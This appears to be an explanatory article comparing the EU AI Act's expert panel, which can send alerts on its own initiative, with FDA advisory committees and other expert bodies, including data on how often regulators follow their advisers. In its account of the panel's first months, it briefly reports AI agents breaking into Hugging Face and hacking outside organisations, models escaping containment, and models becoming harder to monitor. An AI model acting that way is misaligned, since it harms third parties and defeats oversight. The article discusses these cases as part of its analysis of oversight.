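# Expert panels that warn of dangerous AI models: how to make their alerts credible and heeded

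## What a warning panel is, and which ones exist

A warning panel is a standing group of outside experts that may tell an authority, without being asked, that a particular product or model looks dangerous. Such panels are rare. Governments have consulted outside scientists about drugs, chemicals and nuclear reactors for decades, but officials usually decide when to consult them and what to ask. In June 2026 the European Union appointed a 60-member panel that may send a formal warning about an AI model to the office that enforces the EU's AI rules, even if the office has not asked for its opinion.

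The EU panel deals mainly with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out long pieces of work on a computer with little supervision). The company that develops a model knows much more about it than any official does. Officials must therefore either take much of what the company says on trust or find people who can judge its evidence, such as a panel of outside scientists. A panel helps only if its warnings deserve to be believed and somebody acts on them, and appointing distinguished scientists doesn't guarantee either.

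An alert here is a formal, reasoned warning about a named model, sent to a body that can act on it. A newspaper interview in which a panel member voices worry doesn't count, and neither does a report on the dangers of AI in general.

### What sets a warning panel apart

By definition, a warning panel's members come from outside the authority they advise, deal with named products, and can speak without being asked. Bodies that lack any one of these features are more familiar.

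An advisory committee, such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has outside members and discusses named products. But its host agency (the authority that appoints it, staffs it and receives its advice) chooses the questions, so the committee meets about a drug only if the agency asks about it.

A regulator can open a case whenever it likes and, unlike any panel, can order a product off the market. But its staff are insiders with a workload, a budget and past decisions to defend. One reason to have a panel is that its members did not approve the product.

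Auditors are easier to confuse with a warning panel, because they are outsiders who examine one named product, sometimes in far more detail than a panel could. But when the company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope of the audit by contract, the auditor has little room to raise a danger outside that scope, and the company may be the only one to read the result.

Other bodies review a whole field of science. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments rely on its summaries of climate research, but they don't expect it to write to them about a particular power station.

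The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is probably the closest older counterpart to the EU's panel. It has at most fifteen members, all part-time specialists from outside the commission's regular staff. Federal law requires them to review applications for reactor licences, so much of their work comes to them by referral. They have also been able to take up a reactor safety problem on their own initiative, and when they do, they are a warning panel in the full sense. President Trump put this freedom at risk in May 2025, when he ordered the commission to cut the committee's functions to the minimum that the statute requires.

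### How an FDA advisory committee works

Most research on whether agencies listen to outside experts is about the FDA. The FDA decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It has standing advisory committees, most of which cover one area of medicine, such as cancer drugs or vaccines.

The voting members are mainly physicians, scientists and statisticians from universities and hospitals. The agency appoints them for terms of up to four years and treats them as temporary government employees, so federal ethics rules apply to them. The committee usually also has a consumer representative, who votes, and usually a non-voting industry representative. The agency can add temporary voting members for a particular meeting to provide expertise the committee lacks.

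The FDA decides whether to call a committee meeting, and it writes the questions. Since 2007, Congress has required that when a company applies to sell a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency either refer the drug to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not.

The FDA announces the meeting in advance in the government's official gazette and publishes two sets of briefing documents, one from the company and one from the agency's own reviewers. At the meeting, the company presents its evidence first, followed by the reviewers, who sometimes interpret the same trials very differently. The rules then set aside at least an hour for members of the public to speak, many of them patients or their relatives. The committee questions both sides and works through the agency's written questions. Some of these are only for discussion. Members vote on the others simultaneously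 by pressing a button, then each explains their vote for the record. The FDA can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets, but the public can normally watch the rest.

Under the FDA's regulations, the commissioner alone decides what to do with a committee's advice, and the agency may approve or reject a drug even if the committee votes unanimously the other way.

This format is strong on credibility because anyone can watch the company and the reviewers argue over the same data, and can see how each expert voted and why. But the members can't start the process themselves. A cardiologist on the committee who suspects a problem with a drug already on sale can write to the FDA, as any doctor can, but can't call the other members together to vote on it.

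### The EU's scientific panel

The EU panel gets its authority from the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the bloc. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office, which the panel advises and supports. *Article 68*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the panel's tasks. The first is to warn the AI Office of possible "systemic risks", which arise from the most capable models and could spread widely through the economy or society. The panel also helps develop tests and benchmarks of what models can do, advises on which models belong in the more strictly regulated class, and assists national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products in each member state, when they ask.

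Most of that is ordinary advisory work. It is a warning panel because one sentence of its founding rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), lets members "at any time decide to prepare qualified alerts" on their own initiative. "Qualified alert" is the Act's name for an alert from the panel to the AI Office. Sending one requires a majority of the members.

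Under Article 90 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the more strictly regulated class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the law presumes a model belongs to this class once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train it, and that the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

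Only an alert on the first ground is a warning of danger in the everyday sense. An alert on the second is in effect a notice to the AI Office that a powerful model is missing from its list, and the model may have done nothing alarming.

The European Commission appointed all 60 members, the most the rules allow, for renewable 24-month terms. They serve as individuals, not as delegates of an employer or a country. Most work at universities; the rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. None may be employed by an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their specialities include testing what models can do, cyber offence, securing developers' systems and measuring computing power. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

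Nationality also shaped the selection. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. No more than three can come from any one of those countries, and each country that produced a suitable applicant must have at least one. According to the Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members are from these countries. The other eleven include two Americans, two Britons, a Chinese researcher and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. FDA committees have no such quotas, and the panel's 60 members are several times the number at a typical FDA meeting.

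The whole panel will rarely work on one task together. For a given task, the Commission, after consulting the chair, may appoint two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the work and drafts the result. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, supply the secretariat. Under the founding rules, rapporteurs and contributors earn a fee when the AI Office has requested the task. The rules provide no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative, so members do the panel's most distinctive work unpaid, on top of their other jobs. The Commission does reimburse their travel.

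The panel can be confused with the Advisory Forum, which the European Commission announced in the same press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Forum draws its members from industry as well as from universities and civil society. It gives general advice on putting the Act into practice, but only the panel can issue qualified alerts.

### The panel's first six months

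Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor general-purpose models between August 2025, when the rules for them took effect, and August 2026, when it would gain full investigative powers. But the Commission accepted applications until 14 September 2025 and did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

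In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had to answer for incidents of its own. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed cases in which developers had lost control of their models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that help build their successors. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

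The panel contributed to that inquiry by suggesting questions for the AI Office to include in its formal requests for information to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which was one of the subjects of the October meeting.

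In mid-November the chair and vice-chair met the Advisory Forum and the AI Board, which represents the member states. On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person. The AI Office briefed the members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics for future work. The members then began to settle the scope of that work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and related social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

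The panel has apparently never sent a qualified alert. The Commission mentioned none when it updated its description of the panel on 5 November, or in its report of the meeting of 23 November. This is not quite proof, because the founding rules require the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but do not name alerts, and they make an exception for confidential business information. Still, an alert would be hard to keep secret for long, since a majority of 60 people would have had to approve it and the AI Office would have had to inform the AI Board before acting on it.

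So far, the panel has mostly behaved like an advisory committee. It has met with officials, discussed current issues and improved the questions that the AI Office was about to ask. It would be unfair to call this a failure, because the AI Office was already pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic, and an alert about the same incidents would have told it little new. The power to issue alerts unasked matters most when the host agency is focused on other problems or would rather not investigate, and the panel has not yet faced such a case in public.

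### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They publish assessments of the state of the science for all governments to use, and their role is to inform policy without prescribing it. This makes the panel more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than the FDA.

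Suppose members of both panels came to believe that one company's new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The EU members could vote to send an alert to the AI Office, which can demand documents from the developer, test the model and require changes. The UN members could describe the danger in their next report, but they would have nobody to alert, because no UN office can demand a developer's test results or take a model off the market. The UN panel is therefore not a warning panel, though it may well produce the better science of the two, and governments may learn a lot from it.

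### Credible and heeded

An alert is credible when people have good reason to believe it. They do when the panel's members know the subject, have examined relevant evidence and stand to gain nothing from the conclusion, and when others can check at least some of the reasoning. Even a careful panel with good evidence will sometimes be wrong, so a credible alert is not always correct. Credibility also doesn't depend on popularity, since the public can believe a poor warning or ignore a good one.

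An alert is heeded when someone with the power to respond acts on it, even if they don't ban the model. The preamble to the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". An investigation counts as heeding the alert even if it clears the model, but filing the alert without following up does not.

A credible panel may still be ignored, because being credible and being heeded depend on different things. A choice that helps with one can hurt the other. For example, a panel that works closely with its host agency will probably get a hearing more easily but look less independent.

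Credible advice can go unheeded, as it did when the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Two large trials of the drug had given conflicting results, and in November 2020 the agency asked its committee on neurological drugs whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewer was similarly negative. Seven months later the agency approved the drug because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that argument, and a committee that can only answer the agency's questions has no good way to respond when the agency decides on other grounds. Three members resigned after the approval.

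The opposite happened with vaccines in 2025. In June, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on immunisation, and appointed replacements. Later that month the new committee voted against using flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. Years of research had found no evidence of harm from the amounts in vaccines, and slides for the meeting had originally cited a study that did not exist. Kennedy adopted the recommendation in July.

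## How often regulators follow their expert panels

The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers the minutes of 409 meetings that the agency's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021, and what the agency did afterwards. The agency's action matched the committee's majority vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%, a share usually called concordance. Concordance is probably the best statistic there is on whether a regulator listens to outside experts about named products, but a high rate doesn't prove that it does, because an agency can agree with a committee without having paid it any attention.

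In 82 of the 111 missing meetings, the committee didn't vote on any regulatory action, so there was nothing to compare with a decision. It only discussed matters such as how companies should design their trials. Daval and colleagues also left out tied votes and eight votes that were replaced by a later vote on the same drug.

Of the 298 votes that remained, 207 were about whether to approve a new drug, and the FDA followed 182 of them (88%). It followed 51 of 57 votes on new uses for an approved drug (89%) and 23 of 26 on safety measures for drugs already on sale (88%). It also followed six of eight votes on withdrawing an accelerated approval (75%). The FDA grants these approvals on early evidence while it waits for better trials. The share of votes it followed varied little from year to year, with a low of 73% in 2014.

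### Whether the FDA is stricter than its committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found more disagreement. It covered 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015, on medical devices as well as drugs, and the FDA departed from the committee's advice after 22% of them. In three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than the committee, usually by not approving something the committee supported. By contrast, Daval and colleagues found that when the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it had usually approved the drug against the committee's vote.

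Most of this contradiction comes from how long each team waited before recording the outcome. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross gave the agency one year. Daval and colleagues recorded the outcome after one year and again on 30 November 2022, when the average vote on a new drug was more than seven years old. Their two sets of counts for new drugs look like this:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed, one year later | FDA agreed, by November 2022 |
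|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All votes | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

One year after the votes, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that committees supported and approved eight that they opposed. It was therefore stricter than its committees in 73% of the disagreements, almost exactly the proportion that Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found. By November 2022, only five of the supported drugs remained unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 of the opposed ones. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) reports a similar shift toward approval in earlier data, where the FDA held back 48 new products after a favourable vote and later approved 29 of them.

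The one-year figures are also weaker evidence of caution than they appear. Committees vote yes more than twice as often as they vote no, so the FDA has many more yes votes to go against. It went against 15% of the yes votes and 12% of the no votes, which are similar rates.

Later counts with short follow-up give similar results. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA's action within twelve months agreed with the panel's recommendation for 85% of 88 drug meetings. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* describes a tally by 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for these meetings. The firm found 86% agreement across 133 meetings from 2017 to 2022, with twelve rejections after a yes vote and six approvals after a no vote. It counted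 only the FDA's first action after each meeting, so a drug that the agency rejected and later approved counted as a rejection.

Many of these rejections are postponements. The trade publication BioWorld points out that the FDA can ask a company for more information or another study and wait for the result, whereas a committee has to vote on the evidence presented that day.

### What becomes of a no vote

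With time, the FDA also goes against more of its committees' negative votes. It had followed 88% of no votes on new drugs after one year, but only 67% by November 2022. For drugs approved after a no vote, the median time from meeting to approval was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a yes vote.

The FDA didn't necessarily overrule its advisers each time. In two years a company can finish another trial, and the new evidence may justify approval. For example, a committee voted to defer a decision on using the cancer drug pembrolizumab for one type of breast cancer until more trial results came in, and the FDA waited for those results before approving it. But committees also voted to wait for a trial of two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and the FDA approved both before the results were available.

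After a committee votes against a drug, the FDA rarely asks it to vote again on new evidence. Six drugs went back for a second vote, and each time the committee voted yes and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA approved another 20 drugs after a no vote without sending them back (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*), so nobody outside the agency knows whether the committee would have accepted the new data.

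An AI developer could respond to an alert in much the same way, by adding a safeguard or running new tests. If the AI Office then judged the response sufficient without consulting the panel, the alert would lapse quietly, as these no votes did.

### Votes about drugs already on sale

An alert about a released model is more like a vote on a drug that patients already take than a vote on a new one. With both the model and the drug in use, the company earns money from the product, and heeding a warning means restricting something people already have.

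Daval and colleagues found 28 such safety votes, most of them about the wording of labels and seven about whether to withdraw a drug. They could compare 26 of the votes with what the FDA did, and the agency followed 23. In the other three cases, it declined to take the action that the committee had voted for, which was to warn against some uses of steroid injections near the spine, to change the dosage instructions for acetaminophen (paracetamol), and to end over-the-counter sales of epinephrine for nebulisers.

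The eight votes on accelerated approvals also concerned products on the market. Four favoured withdrawal, and the FDA agreed with all of them. It departed from the committee on two of the other four, asking for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab that the committee had voted to keep.

The 88% agreement rate is based on only 26 votes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 96%. Daval and colleagues also don't report how many of those votes favoured action, so in some of the 23 agreements the committee may have seen no need for a new measure and the FDA may have taken none.

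The older data are much less encouraging. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross studied 27 safety votes, and the FDA's action matched only 14 of them. In 12 of the 13 mismatches, Zhang told Brennan, the FDA had not taken the recommended step within a year. The FDA disagreed with 48% of safety votes, compared with about 21% of votes on new products in the same data.

The gap between 14 of 27 and 23 of 26 is probably again due to the length of follow-up, although the two teams covered different years and Zhang, Schwartz and Ross included devices. If that is right, the FDA adopts most of the safety measures its committees ask for but often takes more than a year to do so. A late change to a drug label may still protect patients because the drug stays the same, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by the time a regulator acts.

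Zhang suggested to BioWorld that the FDA is reluctant to take new actions, perhaps to protect its credibility. That would explain why the agency looks strict about new drugs, which stay off the market until it approves them, and lenient about old ones, which stay on the market after a safety vote unless it acts. General-purpose AI models in the EU don't need a licence before release, so if the AI Office hesitated, a suspect model would stay in use.

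### How much agreement chance would produce

A committee and a regulator that both favor most drugs will often agree by chance. Committees supported 147 of the 207 new drugs in the final count, and the FDA eventually approved 162. A committee that voted yes every time would have matched the FDA in 78% of cases.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Imagine shuffling the FDA's 207 decisions and dealing them out to the drugs at random. Committees voted yes 71.0% of the time and the FDA approved 78.3% of the time, so a yes vote would meet an approval in 0.710 × 0.783, or 55.6%, of cases. A no vote would meet a non-approval in 0.290 × 0.217, or 6.3%. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of about 0.62, against the 0.88 that Daval and colleagues observed. Kappa divides the actual improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

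kappa = (0.88 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On new drugs, the FDA and its committees were about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is weaker agreement than the 88% figure suggests. The one-year counts give a similar kappa, about 0.69.

Kappa gives every mismatch equal weight, but a warning panel should care most about whether its negative advice is followed. In 20 of the 25 mismatches on new drugs by November 2022, the FDA approved the drug after a no vote. It had by then gone against a third of its panels' negative advice.

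### Fewer votes to follow

The FDA continued to agree with its committees at about the same rate, but it consulted them less often. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, and meetings on the approval of new drugs fell from 26 to 8. Daval and Kesselheim also found that 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 had gone before a committee first, compared with 6%, or three drugs, in 2021. According to RAPS, the society for regulatory affairs professionals, the FDA consulted a committee about 114 of the 482 new drugs it approved over the whole period.

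The concordance rate doesn't reflect a decline like this in the number of meetings. If the FDA had called only one meeting a year and followed the panel's advice each time, the rate would have been 100%.

The reason the meetings became rarer is uncertain. They take a lot of preparation, and the agency may have come to rely more on its own reviewers. The COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed in 2020 and 2021, but the committees were meeting online by then, which should have made them easier to convene.

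In 2025 the FDA's leaders opposed advisory committee meetings more openly. The agency's committees held 38 meetings in total in 2024 but only 11 between January and early November 2025, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025). The head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, reportedly said of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed." No drug application went before a committee between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

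Then the leadership changed again. By July 2026, BioSpace was reporting several new meetings under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, who had said publicly that he wanted more of them. In September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its process. The FDA's use of committees probably shifted over those eighteen months because different people were deciding whether to ask for advice, since the science of drug approval can't have changed much.

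### Persuasion, prediction or selection

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The committee may persuade the FDA. It may instead vote for what it expects the FDA to do anyway. Or the FDA may choose the cases, members and questions so that the vote favours a decision it already wants. All three would produce a figure like 88%, but only persuasion would mean that the advice affected the FDA's decision.

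The best evidence that panel votes sway regulators is fairly old. *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011) examines decisions from 1997 to 2006 and estimates that a larger share of yes votes made approval of a drug more likely and quicker. A research review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), found 15 studies of what sways the FDA besides trial results. Only Lavertu and Weimer's set out to estimate the influence of committee votes. The others that dealt with votes counted how often the FDA's decisions matched them.

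Even that estimate has a weakness, because a drug with excellent trial results will win more votes and will also win approval sooner, whether or not the FDA considers the votes. Forrest and colleagues note that few of the 15 studies took account of the clinical evidence. The same problem affects the finding by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross that the FDA agrees more often with committees that are nearly unanimous. The agency may give more weight to those votes, or the evidence in those cases may have been clearer.

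FDA advisory committees do seem to learn something from their discussions that the agency could use. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to model statistically how members' beliefs change as they question the company and the FDA's reviewers. In the model, cutting the discussion short made recommendations considerably less accurate. This is more consistent with committees persuading the FDA than with committees just repeating the briefing documents, but it doesn't show that the FDA changed its mind. Nor does the FDA's agreement with a committee prove that the advice was good. The researchers estimated that seven of the 15 committees had a better than 80% chance of making a correct recommendation, while four had a chance below 50%. Whether a recommendation counts as correct depends on the model's assumptions, because the researchers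 did not check how the drugs turned out in patients.

A committee's vote may predict the FDA's decision without influencing it, because the committee and the agency work from much the same material. Members may also pick up from the FDA reviewers' briefing which way the agency leans. Even without such a cue, two competent groups that read the same trials will often reach the same conclusion independently.

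According to Daval and Kesselheim, the FDA doesn't routinely explain why it calls or skips a meeting, or why it chooses the questions it asks. Forrest and colleagues warn that if the agency uses committees selectively, the agreement may be "partly artifactual". Lavertu and Weimer found that the FDA tends to consult a committee when the science is uncertain or the political stakes are high. The 88% figure is more impressive than it looks if committees get the hardest cases, but less impressive if the agency avoids meetings it expects to lose.

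The questions the FDA asks its panels also matter. In the olaparib case, it asked whether the results supported an accelerated approval or whether the decision should wait for a larger trial, and the committee voted 11 to 2 to wait. The agency approved the drug anyway, and it later approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a committee vote against it. If the FDA writes its questions to get the answer it wants, it doesn't always succeed.

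A cruder method is to choose the experts. In 2025 the FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, convened "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause. Worst Pills, Best Pills News reported that FDA leaders handpicked the members and that the panels bypassed the usual committee procedures. Agreement between the FDA's decisions and those panels would be little evidence that the agency follows independent advice.

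It is hard to tell from the FDA's change of leadership whether its committees had been persuading the agency or predicting its decisions. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies in which the agency went against three of seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. This could have happened because the committees had learned to predict the old leaders and predicted the new ones less well, or because they had persuaded the old leaders and the new ones didn't want to listen. Seven votes are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

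Better records could help distinguish between these explanations. The most useful would be a sealed note, written by the agency's reviewers before the meeting, stating what the agency intended to do. If the agency's intention differed from the committee's vote, and its final decision then moved towards the vote, that would be evidence of persuasion. If the intention and the vote hardly ever differed, prediction or selection would be more likely.

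A fixed rule about which products go to a committee would prevent selective referral. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that committees review every drug with a new active ingredient, either before approval or soon after. If the FDA had done this, researchers could have compared votes and decisions across all such drugs, not just those the agency chose to refer. They would still have needed drafts of the voting questions to see whether officials had steered the answer.

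Close votes offer another way to test whether a panel's vote influences the FDA, and the data already exist. A drug that wins by 7 to 6 is probably much like one that loses by 6 to 7, so if the FDA approved far more of the narrow winners, the vote itself would seem to matter. However, there may be too few close votes for a firm answer. And if the FDA listened carefully but sensibly treated both results as a split among the experts, it would approve narrow winners and narrow losers at similar rates.

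### From invited votes to uninvited alerts

The FDA asked for each of these votes. It was already considering an application or a safety question, had decided that outside advice would help, and in most cases had to make a decision whatever the committee thought. By contrast, an alert from the EU's panel may reach an office that has no open case on the model and can carry on with its other work.

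Alerts also differ from votes on new drugs in that they are always unwelcome to the developer, and often to the officials who would have to investigate. About two-thirds of the drug votes favoured approval, which is what the company wanted. The figures for negative votes and safety votes are therefore a better guide than the overall 88%, but even they probably overstate how often alerts will be followed. The FDA took more than a year to act on nearly half of the safety votes it had asked for, so the AI Office may well be slower to act on warnings it didn't ask for, unless the rules set a deadline.

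In one respect, though, uninvited alerts would be better evidence of influence. The panel chooses the model and frames the problem, so the host agency can't produce agreement by picking convenient cases. The panel still could, because members who wanted a good record might send alerts only when they knew the AI Office already shared their worry. Even a 100% agreement rate would then be very weak evidence that the panel had influenced the Office.

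Concordance would also miss any influence a panel has without a vote. When the EU panel suggested questions for the AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, it may have changed what the office asked for, but there was no alert to compare with the office's action. To measure the effect of an alert, the AI Office would need to record, on the day the alert arrived, what it knew about the model and what it planned to do.

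## What should set off an alert

Three things can trigger work on an alert: a request from the host agency to examine a model, a rule written in advance that requires the panel to examine it, or the members' own decision to do so. The choice of trigger matters because it determines who can stop an alert before anyone starts writing it.

### Requests from the host agency

A request from the agency is the simplest trigger to run. The agency knows which models worry its staff and can share its files, and an official who asked for a warning will probably read it.

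The agency can block this trigger by keeping quiet, as the FDA does whenever it decides that a drug needs no committee meeting. Just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even acting in good faith, a unit of that size could overlook a dangerous model because everyone was busy with another one.

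National authorities in the EU can also ask for the panel's help, but only through the AI Office. The European Commission's founding rules for the panel give the office two weeks to accept a request or refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. A Polish regulator worried about a model that the AI Office considered safe would therefore need the office's consent to consult the panel.

### The panel's own initiative

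Members of the EU panel can start preparing an alert without an official's permission, and Article 7(2) of the panel's founding rules sets no minimum number of members for doing so. Sending the alert requires yes votes from 31 of the 60 members. Not responding therefore has the same effect as voting no, so an alert can fail if too many members are away in August.

The AI Office has some say over the procedure for alerts, though it can't veto one. The secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, proposes the panel's rules of procedure, and the panel needs its agreement to adopt them. Those rules may add steps to the alert process.

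Inertia is probably a bigger problem than obstruction. Each of 60 busy members can assume that a colleague who knows the model better will speak up first. Members also start with little information beyond what the developer and the press have published, so they will tend to notice a danger only once it is public.

### The EU's two grounds for an alert

However the work starts, the European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to have "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk.

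"Reason to suspect" is a low bar, since the panel doesn't have to prove anything or wait for harm to occur. But the suspected risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable", which is much narrower. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm, but it doesn't define those two adjectives. No alert has yet tested the wording, so any reading is partly a guess.

"Concrete" most naturally excludes arguments about models in general, such as a claim that any model trained with a certain amount of computing power could be dangerous. Members would have to describe how this particular model could cause harm. "Identifiable" suggests that they must also say what the harm is. Researchers might distrust a model whose behaviour nobody can monitor well, yet have no specific danger to put in an alert because they can't tell what the model would do. "At Union level" seems to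 exclude harm to a single firm or town, and perhaps harm that occurs entirely outside the EU.

The hardest case is a model used only inside its developer's laboratory. Article 90 covers general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption.

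The Commission disagrees, and told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on the developer of an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that experts have not settled how far the AI Office's powers extend before a model's release. The Commission's view is more convincing for a model that the developer intends to sell than for a prototype that it will never release.

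The panel could send an alert about an internal model anyway and leave the question of jurisdiction to the Commission. But if the AI Office preferred not to act, it would have a defensible legal reason to close the alert. Lawmakers should explicitly add internal use to the first ground, because a developer's most capable model exists inside the company before it is released.

The Article 51 ground is more mechanical because the law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can contest this presumption. Before designating a model below that threshold, the Commission considers factors such as its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size of its training data and its number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

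A common approximation lets outsiders estimate the number of training operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the line. But leading developers seldom publish their parameter or token counts, and the formula omits later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on how well it does.

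### Stopping rules in clinical trials

The 10^25 presumption is a simple rule fixed in advance, and medicine uses more refined ones. A large clinical trial usually has a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside physicians and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. The company paying for the trial normally doesn't see these interim results. Before the trial starts, its organisers set a boundary, and if the results cross it, the committee considers whether to advise them to stop the trial.

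The boundary has to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a drug does nothing, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting an effect. If the committee ran that test at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive would rise to about 14%.

The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used solution in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979). It uses the z-score, which is the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. With a single look, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant at the 5% level. With five looks, the boundary at look *k* is:

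z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of the data | z-score needed | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The chance of a false positive across all five looks stays at 5%. The early boundaries are strict because the formula requires the same total difference between the groups at every look. At the first look, only a fifth of the patients have contributed to that total, so the average difference per patient must be five times as large as at the end, which almost never happens by chance. The final boundary is barely above 1.96, so the trial loses very little by looking early. An alternative by the statistician Stuart Pocock uses about 2.41 at every look, which makes it easier to stop early and harder to get a positive result at the end.

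These boundaries mainly protect against declaring too soon that a drug works. Committees often accept weaker evidence that it does harm. The Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormone treatment enrolled about 16,600 women and was planned to last 8.5 years. In 2002 its monitoring committee advised stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancer results had crossed the boundary for harm and an overall index of benefits and harms supported stopping.

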